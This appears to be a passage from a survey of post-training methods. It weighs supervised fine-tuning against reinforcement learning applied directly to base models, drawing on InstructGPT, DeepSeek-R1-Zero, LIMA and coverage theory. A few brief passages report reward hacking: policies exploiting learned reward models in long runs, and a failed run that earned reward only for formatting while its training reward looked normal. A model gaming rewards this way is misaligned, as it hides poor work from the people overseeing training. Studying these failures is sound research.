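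Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as updating beliefs. The starting model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for whole sequences of states in agent tasks. On this view, the starting model is part of the goal's definition, and any summary to which that model assigns zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

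Korbak and colleagues also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. They concede that for summarization one might want only the best output, but argue that a full distribution is still useful, for example for measuring the model's uncertainty.

How much the starting model matters depends on $\beta$. Suppose every acceptable summary scores exactly one point higher than every unacceptable one. The optimum then multiplies the odds of an acceptable summary by $e^{1/\beta}$:

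| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Optimum from a 2% start | Optimum from a 40% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.3% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 83% |
| 0.35 | 17 | 26% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The anchor argument is strong at $\beta=0.5$, where the same reward and penalty take one policy to 13% and the other to 83%, and further training would not close the gap. But Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$ in their main runs. At that value the factor is $e^{20}$, and both policies have practically the same optimum.

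When the penalty is weak, two other things still limit reinforcement learning. First, the optimum is where unlimited training would end, but a real run has to find good summaries before it can reinforce them. Second, the reward model can be wrong. If it scores a bad summary one point too high, that summary's odds at the optimum rise by the same factor of 485 million. Reward models make more such mistakes far from their training data.

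Even a weak penalty rules out gibberish. Suppose the policy learned to write one fixed string of 40 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the reference model gave that string no more probability than chance. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty would be at least about 22 points of reward. This protection only requires a reference model that assigns gibberish a low probability, and any fluent base model does.

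Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rate outputs from models trained with different values of $\beta$. Values of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This fits the calculation, since at 2 the optimum barely differs from the starting model, and at 0 there is no penalty for strange outputs that the reward model scores highly.

In practice, researchers have often used the penalty to control how far the policy moves. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers chose the coefficient ad hoc to keep the divergence within a range they thought reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping the run once the policy has moved a set distance. The starting model may thus constrain the final one mainly because training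 ends before the policy has moved very far.

Yet reinforcement learning can still move a policy a long way from its supervised start. Stiennon and colleagues report that the divergence between the two was 1.8 in an early run with $\beta=0.35$, but 18 for the final smaller policy and 14 for the final larger one, both with $\beta=0.05$. A policy would have a divergence of 14 if it wrote only summaries from a set that the starting model produced about once in 1.2 million samples. Choosing the best of 512 samples corresponds to a divergence of only 5.2. Some of this distance probably reflects a narrower choice of wording and not better content. Still, reinforcement learning can move by small steps to summaries that direct sampling from the starting model would almost never produce.

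### What coverage theory proves

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned the search argument into a theorem. They describe the starting model by its *coverage coefficient*, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response to any prompt:

$$C=\max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

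A small $C$ means good coverage. In the invented example with $\beta=0.05$, $C$ is about 50 for the 2% model and 2.5 for the 40% model. Each value is also the average number of samples that model needs to produce one acceptable summary.

The theory rests on several assumptions. The learner can ask for a response's reward, which may be noisy but is correct on average. It can also draw samples from the starting model, or, in a more generous version, from any policy that it might train. Every such policy has the form

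$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numerical features of the response and training adjusts only their weights $\theta$. This resembles freezing a network and training just its last layer. The optimal policy must also have this form.

Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove a lower limit on the work any algorithm must do in the worst case. With enough features, it must either ask for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

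$$\min\{\,C,\;e^{1/(2\beta)}\,\}$$

In the proof, a single response earns a high reward, and the learner doesn't know which one. It can find this response either by guessing the weights that would make it likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in $d$, or by sampling from the starting model about $C$ times.

Coverage affects how much computing is needed more than how much data is needed. The number of reward queries that an earlier algorithm, XPO, needs does not grow with $C$, but XPO is hard to run. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only with policies of this form can be efficient in both reward queries and computing. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many samples from the starting model and queries rewards only for those that differ in some new respect. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially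 with $C$, so good coverage is sufficient as well as necessary in this setting. Foster and colleagues class PPO as a passive exploration method, meaning that it relies on good responses turning up by chance.

One result from Foster and colleagues makes poor coverage look less serious. A whole summary can be very improbable even though no single token in it is. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of each of 40 tokens, $C$ is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, while the largest factor for any one token is only 2. They give an algorithm whose running time depends on the factor per token. It must be able to resume writing from partial responses, and it also assumes that the optimal policy has the same simple form at every token.

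The largest open question is whether the algorithms extend to full neural networks. The hidden-response proof also fits hard mathematics problems, where a nearly correct answer may earn nothing, better than it fits summaries, where including one more important fact usually improves the score. Most importantly for the supervised stage, the theory assumes a starting model is already available. Foster and colleagues say that this model typically comes from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, but the theorem depends only on its coverage.

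### Comparisons

Before a reward model can guide the search, labelers have to compare summaries, and these have to come from somewhere. Suppose they compare 10,000 pairs, each consisting of two independent samples from the same model. With the invented shares of 2% and 40%, the pairs would divide as follows:

| Pair | From the 2% model | From the 40% model |
|---|---|---|
| Both unacceptable | 9,604 | 3,600 |
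| One acceptable | 392 | 4,800 |
| Both acceptable | 4 | 1,600 |

A labeler can still choose between two failures, but a choice between a list of reading questions and a reader's comment provides little information about what a summary should include. The reward model needs some pairs that contrast a summary with a failure, and it needs pairs of acceptable summaries to learn what makes one better than another. Knowing the difference between acceptable summaries matters most late in training, when most of the policy's outputs are acceptable, and the 2% model supplies only four pairs in which both summaries are acceptable.

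The early projects collected their comparisons mostly from better models. Stiennon and colleagues list no base-model summaries among the sources for their final reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised policies and some from PPO policies. Neither group tested the alternative, so the claim that a reward model learns little from weak pairs rests on plausible reasoning rather than experiment.

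The samples also do not have to come from the model that will become the policy. In about 44% of Stiennon and colleagues' pairs, one of the two summaries was the Reddit user's own. A team could compare human summaries with one another, use another model's summaries, or prompt a base model with examples and discard the obvious failures. Most of these options still require good summaries from some source, but none requires fine-tuning the policy on them.

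Starting the reward model from a supervised model seems to matter even less. Ouyang and colleagues started their reward model from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks, and found similar results with plain GPT-3 or their supervised model as the starting point.

### Length, stopping and staying on task

Ouyang and colleagues give examples of the task gap. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When asked to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list, it added the baking instructions. InstructGPT also began with the baking instructions, but then it gave the list. The researchers chose the frog prompt to show InstructGPT following instructions in other languages, and the recipe prompt as one of five that show a range of tasks, but they did not pick among the outputs.

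Mistakes of form make search much harder because their probabilities multiply. Suppose that a base model attempts a summary 20% of the time, that a quarter of those attempts stop at the right point, and that 40% of the ones that stop properly have acceptable content. If these chances are independent, the share of acceptable outputs is

$$0.20\times 0.25\times 0.40 = 2\%$$

Now suppose that supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to always attempt a summary and stop in time, but teaches it nothing about content. The share rises to 40%, so the entire difference between the two models in the search example could come from form. This also explains how one short pass over casually written Reddit summaries could help the next stage so much, even though many of them are poor.

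Reinforcement learning can also teach form, but less directly, because the policy gets a single score for the whole output. If it writes a good summary and then adds a made-up reader comment, the whole output gets a low score, and PPO's value function has to learn which tokens lowered it. By contrast, the end-of-text marker in a demonstration shows the policy exactly where to stop.

### Whether the start must come from demonstrations

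These arguments all support giving reinforcement learning a good starting point, but a supervised stage is only one way to provide it. This is clearest for the form of the output. A prompt with a few examples made GPT-3 much better at news summaries without changing its parameters, and a program can cut off an output at the first line break. If the 2% model fails mainly because it strays from the task, such measures might considerably raise its share of good summaries before any further training.

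The case for demonstrations is stronger when the desired form is an arbitrary convention. Nothing in pretraining would make a model favor summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, the range in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. But a reward that penalizes the wrong length can still teach the right one if the model sometimes produces it. Demonstrations are hard to replace when no prompt produces acceptable outputs often enough for the model to learn from them through reinforcement learning.

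Even when reinforcement learning needs demonstrations, they don't have to come in a separate stage. Jiang and colleagues describe training methods that use reinforcement learning while the policy is scoring well and return to demonstrations when its scores fall below a threshold. Other methods give the policy the opening of a good answer and let it write the rest. Both kinds of method use demonstrations to help the policy find good answers, but only where its own search is failing.

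The need for an anchor is the weakest argument for starting with demonstrations. At the values of $\beta$ that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used, the KL penalty mostly excludes text to which any base model would also assign low probability. A base model can even serve as the reference. InstructGPT's training had lowered scores on some standard language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues tried to reverse this with a stronger penalty. This failed in much the same way whether they measured the penalty from the supervised model or from GPT-3. The choice of reference would matter more with a large $\beta$, because a base model would pull the policy back toward off-task text.

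Ouyang and colleagues also varied the starting policy. They trained it on demonstrations for one or two epochs, with ordinary pretraining text making up 0%, 10% or 50% of the training mix. The version with 10% did best, but they concluded that PPO's results were not very sensitive to these choices. This suggests that a little supervised training provides much of the benefit. It does not show what happens with none, because every starting policy they list had at least one epoch of demonstrations. Ranzato and colleagues did remove the supervised stage, but their network had no pretraining, so neither experiment tested RL applied directly to a fluent base model.

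## The case that a base model is a good enough start

The argument for applying RL directly to a base model is that pretraining may have already taught it the skills it needs. Web text contains questions followed by answers, problems followed by worked solutions, and articles followed by abstracts, so the model may lack only a cue for when to use each skill. A prompt can supply the cue, and training with a reward can then make good outputs more frequent. If that is right, paying people to write thousands of demonstrations adds very little.

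### A prompt in place of demonstrations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted base models of up to 52 billion parameters to act as helpful assistants. They wrote 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and placed this text before every request. The models mostly replied in the manner of that assistant.

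A prompt this long takes up much of the space a model has for text, and the model has to process it for every request. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text is not a substitute, because it changes which texts the model expects in general rather than giving it a particular text to continue. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not expect 64 without preceding numbers, though it can continue a sequence once one begins.

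*Context distillation* removes the prompt and keeps its effect. Let $C$ be the prompt, $p_0$ the base model, and $x$ a text from a large collection. Training adjusts a copy of the model, $p_\theta$, to reduce

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid C,\,x_{<t})\;\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Given the prompt, the base model assigns probabilities to the next token at each position in the text. The copy learns to assign the same probabilities without the prompt. Suppose someone asks what to take to the beach. Without the prompt, the base model might give 30% to a token that starts another question and 10% to one that starts an answer. With the prompt, it might give them 1% and 70%, and the copy learns to match those probabilities. The training target at each position is the base model's full set of probabilities, whereas in supervised fine-tuning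 it is the one token a person wrote.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then ran reinforcement learning from such a model. Half of the text they used for the distillation came from pretraining data and half from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They formatted each StackExchange question and a top-rated answer as a conversation. They stored the 50 most probable next tokens at each position, grouped all other tokens into one category, and trained on 350 million tokens.

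This project filled all four roles without a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The distilled model generated the first responses that crowd workers compared, and served as both the starting policy and the reference for the KL penalty. The reward model began as a plain pretrained model and was trained on comparisons mined from public websites, then on human comparisons. Crowd workers preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

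Bai and colleagues contrast their method with InstructGPT's, since their fine-tuning happened "purely through RL" and distillation is "much more like simple prompting". This slightly overstates the difference. The prompt consists of 14 demonstrations. The distillation used more than fifty times as many tokens as the supervised stage on Reddit summaries, and much of that text was good human answers, although the model was not trained to reproduce them. The smaller models also learned from the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities, which is closer to imitating a stronger model than to prompting. Still, the method replaced thousands of written demonstrations with 14. Distillation may have reduced quality somewhat, because contractors in the earlier study preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. Neither paper compares this starting point with ordinary supervised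 fine-tuning.

The method isn't specific to conversation. A team could take a five-example prompt, like the one that helped GPT-3 summarize news, distill it into the base model, and start reinforcement learning from there. This would use five good summaries instead of about 117,000 casual ones.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the examples altogether. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their template described a conversation in which an assistant reasons about a question and then answers it, with the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. The template ended at the start of the assistant's turn.

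The reward had two equally weighted parts. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with the known one or ran a program against test cases, and a format reward checked for the tags. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that policies exploit them in long runs.

They also replaced PPO with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which needs no value function. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others:

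$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, and those with a negative $A_i$ become less probable. If one of the 16 answers is correct and the format rewards are equal, the correct answer gets an $A_i$ of about 3.9 and the others get about −0.26 each. If all 16 are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which is the simplest case of the search problem.

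The search problem was mild for this model. Before reinforcement learning, it already answered 15.6% of questions correctly on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. If its chance of success were the same on every question, it would get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 93% of them. Real questions vary, and some would be out of reach. Over 10,400 steps, in which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, its AIME accuracy rose to 77.9%, or 86.7% when its most common answer over repeated attempts was counted. Its answers grew much longer and more often included checks and new attempts, without any demonstrations of either.

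Guo and colleagues also penalized divergence from the base model only lightly and briefly. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and they replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

### Why DeepSeek brought back a supervised stage

R1-Zero solved problems well but wrote poorly. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it then gave the final result without explaining it. It also did less well on writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. These weaknesses are unsurprising because the reward covered only correct answers and tags.

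Guo and colleagues therefore began training DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users, with a "cold start", a supervised stage on thousands of examples. They describe the motive as mainly product-driven. Most of the reasoning in these examples came from R1-Zero. The researchers sampled its solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had annotators rewrite some in a natural conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The cold start was followed by reinforcement learning, a second supervised stage, and a final round of reinforcement learning that added learned rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the second supervised stage used about 800,000 samples.

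Guo and colleagues report scores for each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. IFEval tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's.

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start only | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
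| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Direct RL alone reached nearly the final AIME score and did better than the finished model on CNMO and GPQA. The supervised stages mainly improved instruction-following and style, though the largest single gain on AlpacaEval came from the last round of reinforcement learning. The table also supports the use of demonstrations, since a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. But those examples depended on R1-Zero, so direct RL had to come first.

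A better reward might have fixed some of R1-Zero's faults without any demonstrations. When training R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which reduced language mixing but slightly lowered performance. Readability is harder to put into a rule. For tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists, they used supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Summaries also lack a reliable check, so R1-Zero's success with checkable answers does not show whether direct RL works with learned rewards.

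### Direct RL at every stage of pretraining

DeepSeek tested one very large base model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked how much pretraining direct RL needs. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies, or *checkpoints*, along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran direct RL, supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, all on the same questions. The InstructGPT and MIXER work did not include this comparison.

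The questions came from OpenMathInstruct, which has about 23 worked solutions per problem. Supervised fine-tuning used one randomly chosen solution for each problem. Reinforcement learning used GRPO and only the final answers, with 32 samples per question and a partial reward of 0.1 for correct formatting. Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, so they compared final results rather than results after equal training time. Reinforcement learning took several days, while supervised fine-tuning took a few hours.

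On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of them on a single attempt, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. After direct RL, it solved about 18% with no examples. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL matched the two-stage procedure on pass@1 and beat supervised fine-tuning alone, and all three scored about the same on pass@8 and pass@32.

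If all questions were equally hard, a policy that is right 2% of the time would find at least one correct answer in 32 samples for about 48% of them. But more samples do not help indefinitely. In a separate test on a finished one-billion-parameter model, 5 and 64 samples per question led to similar final accuracy, and using 5 took less computation.

Early direct RL was unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed even though they differed from successful ones only in their random seed. The reported scores come from the favorable seeds. In one failed run, the reward on held-out questions stalled at about 10%, all of it for formatting rather than correct answers. The reward on the training questions was nearly the same as in a successful run, so a developer watching it would have had no warning. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

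Direct RL was weaker on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved on the base model but stayed behind the two-stage procedure throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from it than the small model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining worked better. Direct RL then matched supervised fine-tuning alone and narrowed the gap to the two-stage procedure. Across all these experiments, a checkpoint's pass@k before RL predicted its pass@k afterwards well, as the coverage theory of Foster and colleagues suggests.

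The ranking also changed when supervised fine-tuning used all of the roughly 23 solutions per problem. It then beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and adding RL to it gave the best pass@1. Bansal and colleagues regard one solution per problem as the realistic case, because many good solutions are expensive to obtain. The Reddit data likewise has one human summary per post.

### Range of answers and general ability

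Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or only makes it choose more reliably among those it could already produce. If pass@1 rises while pass@32 stays flat or falls, the model has narrowed its range of solutions. Bansal and colleagues saw this narrowing only in the two-stage procedure, where supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. With reinforcement learning alone, both measures rose. They suggest that because supervised fine-tuning has already shown the model a solution to each question, reinforcement learning refines those solutions instead of exploring others.

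These changes start from different levels. The two procedures ended with about the same pass@32 from 10 billion tokens on, so the result shows that direct RL can widen a model's range, but not that it produces a wider final range than the other procedure.

Direct RL has a clearer advantage in preserving other abilities. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether it used one solution per problem or all of them. Direct RL left the scores essentially unchanged. Some of this difference may come from the training settings. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, and the model made about five passes through only mathematical solutions. OpenAI's supervised stage for Reddit summaries was a single short pass, which might do less damage.

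Bansal and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. At each step, one optimizer proposes a change $\Delta^{\text{RL}}$ from a batch of the model's own answers and another proposes a change $\Delta^{\text{SFT}}$ from a batch of demonstrations. The model then moves by the average:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_k^{\text{RL}}+\Delta_k^{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Each optimizer keeps its own running statistics, so the size of one signal does not distort the other. Of the methods that use one solution per problem, this method had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint, and it preserved general ability about as well as direct RL. Its pass@1 was lower than that of both direct RL and supervised fine-tuning, contrary to the abstract's claim that it wins across metrics. The experiment supports dropping the separate supervised stage but not the demonstrations.

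### Demonstrations hidden in pretraining

These results don't necessarily show that reinforcement learning works without demonstrations. The pretraining data may have included demonstrations, in which case some of the supervised stage in effect took place during pretraining. The mix that Bansal and colleagues used includes FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers. The extra tokens that made direct RL work on MATH include about 1.1 billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, most of them in conversational form.

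Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for signs of this in well-known base models. They gave the models 500 questions from MATH and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response was an attempt to answer or just continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models attempted to answer every question, even without a template. Liu and colleagues then tested two math versions of Qwen2.5 on five benchmarks with different prompts. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

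| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The Qwen models did best when given only the bare question, even though worked examples should help a model that only continues text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined directly to answers, and call them "SFT-like". This matters for interpreting the many experiments that apply RL directly to Qwen. With R1-Zero's template, RL raised the smaller model's score from about 8% to about 40%. But the untrained model already scored 33% on the bare question, so roughly 25 of those 32 points only recovered what was lost by using the template.

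The same suspicion is not enough to dismiss R1-Zero. Without a template, R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, answered questions less often than any other model in the test, and Liu and colleagues describe it as nearly a pure base model. It answered much more often with R1-Zero's template. It also sometimes rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's training amplified a behavior the model already had. Guo and colleagues write that they put no synthetic data into its pretraining, but that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Its pretraining data therefore included demonstrations, although nobody had trained it to behave like an assistant.

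*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how changing the pretraining data affects direct RL. The same RL procedure substantially improved Qwen2.5-3B but barely improved Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which tended during training to state an answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. The researchers then pretrained the Llama model on 20 billion more tokens before RL, using a different data mix in each run.

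Good mathematical web text mattered most. Replacing a tenth of it with questions and short worked solutions brought further gains only when instruction data made up 1% of the mix, and only after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Longer worked solutions helped more but made training unstable, and adding instruction data did not fix the instability. With a much larger training run of 220 billion tokens, Llama models caught up with Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning.

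These results suggest that instruction data helps direct RL but does not fully explain its success. Documents and demonstrations are hard to separate here, though, because Wang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model to clean up the web text in their largest collection. Liu and colleagues also found that more mathematical pretraining made Llama-3.2-3B respond much better to direct RL. In their tests, a version of the model trained on the FineMath collection did well, whereas Wang and colleagues got only marginal gains from a FineMath subset and saw the same repetition as before.

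The most direct evidence comes from models whose pretraining data researchers chose themselves. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical text mixed with up to three sets of problems and solutions. Each set had its own recognizable format for solutions, such as short programs or ordinary language. They then ran reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. Within the first pass through the questions, a model with 150 million parameters switched to writing almost all its answers in the format of one set, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. Repeating that set more often in pretraining led to larger gains from reinforcement learning.

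Direct RL in this case mostly selected among demonstrations that were already in the model's pretraining data. It usually settled on the format in which the model was most accurate, but in one run it settled on a less accurate format and overall accuracy fell. Pass@64 also declined slightly in the main experiment, even though there was no supervised stage before RL. That seems to contradict the claim that narrowing happens only after supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues' explanation could still hold, because the pretraining sets contained millions of solutions to problems modeled on the training questions, and a model pretrained on such solutions may behave much like one fine-tuned on them.

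The objection therefore refutes the strong claim that reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations of any kind. It matters less to someone deciding whether to add a supervised stage to a modern base model, since that person benefits from whatever was in the model's pretraining data. The choice of base model then becomes more important. Qwen and Llama base models differed in a similar way on news summaries.

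Pretraining almost always includes some implicit supervision for summarization, because any large crawl of the web contains abstracts, headlines and posts that end with their own TL;DR. This was true even of GPT-2's training text, which was collected before chatbot answers had spread across the web. In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2 to summarize by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage. Pretraining data is much less likely to include examples of a particular client's house style.

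## The case that good demonstrations do most of the work

If pretraining has already taught a model most of what it needs to summarize well, a small number of excellent examples might be enough to bring out that ability, and reinforcement learning would add only a little. A team that accepts this view would still use supervised fine-tuning, but would prefer a thousand carefully written summaries to OpenAI's 117,000 casual ones.

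### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of this view, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

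Zhou and colleagues chose the 1,000 responses carefully. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange. Each had at least ten net votes and 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and none used the first person. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. They trained the model on the full set many times, and its responses kept improving even as it got worse at predicting held-out text. They therefore picked the final version by looking at its outputs.

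Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 requests. They liked its response at least as much as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as much as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. They also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models had different base models. In a cleaner comparison, LIMA usually did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from another project, Alpaca, about fifty times as many as LIMA used.

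To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the rating by about half a point. Training on varied questions worked better than training only on how-to questions with equally well-written answers. Increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold made no difference.

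"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" acknowledges that good demonstrations take a lot of effort to write, and that its model is less robust than commercial products because an unlucky sample during decoding can produce a weak response.

### How few tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. Llama-2-7B-chat, which had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

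The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two models trained only with supervised fine-tuning differed from their base models about as rarely. Most of the tokens that the base models ranked lower expressed style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot", while facts mostly appeared where the base and tuned models agreed. The differences were largest near the start of an answer.

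This comparison overstates how similar the two models' outputs would be. The base model was always continuing a good answer that another model had begun, so it never had to start one or recover from its own mistakes. If agreement at each position were independent, the base model writing alone would reproduce a 40-token summary exactly in $0.777^{40}$ of cases, or about one in 24,000. A few changed tokens can also matter a lot, for example when they state a price.

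Lin and colleagues then tried to do without tuning. They preceded each request with some general instructions and three examples written in the style of a chatbot. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety.

| Base model | No examples | Three styled examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
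| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models scored higher with the prompt than their tuned versions did. With plainly written examples and no instructions, Llama-2-7B's score rose only to 3.18, so much of the gain came from how the prompt was written. Lin and colleagues still expect some tasks, including programming and mathematics, to need tuning.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

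Style can also mislead whoever judges the responses. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA-trained model got many of the math test questions wrong, yet GPT-4o preferred its responses more often. This result weakens the evidence from LIMA's own preference tests, particularly for summaries, where a reader may not notice a false statement.

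Critics also objected that the hypothesis was too vague to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, responded with a definition. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

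$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights, so all three can be compared by length. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

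The results support part of the hypothesis. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks. But getting the best performance out of a base model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Models that had been trained further reached the same level with far shorter programs. The later training made it much easier to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible.

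The measure leaves out how hard the program is to find. A small set of weight changes could come from a thousand demonstrations or from a long run of reinforcement learning. A short program is therefore evidence that pretraining supplied the ability, but it doesn't show that demonstrations are the best way to bring it out.

Other evidence suggests that later training changes more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) linked a decline in models' judgments about texts to changes in the network's early layers, which affected how the models used the text when processing the question. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each create new capabilities or elicit existing ones. Strong demonstrations may teach a model behavior it would not have produced on its own, and reinforcement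 learning under a heavy KL penalty may only amplify behavior the model already has.

Two experiments from 2024 come closer to testing what reinforcement learning adds once the demonstrations are good. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) studied training in which a language model supplies the feedback. Developers often took demonstrations from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and feedback from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. This mismatch explained nearly all of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses did better than the existing two-stage methods.

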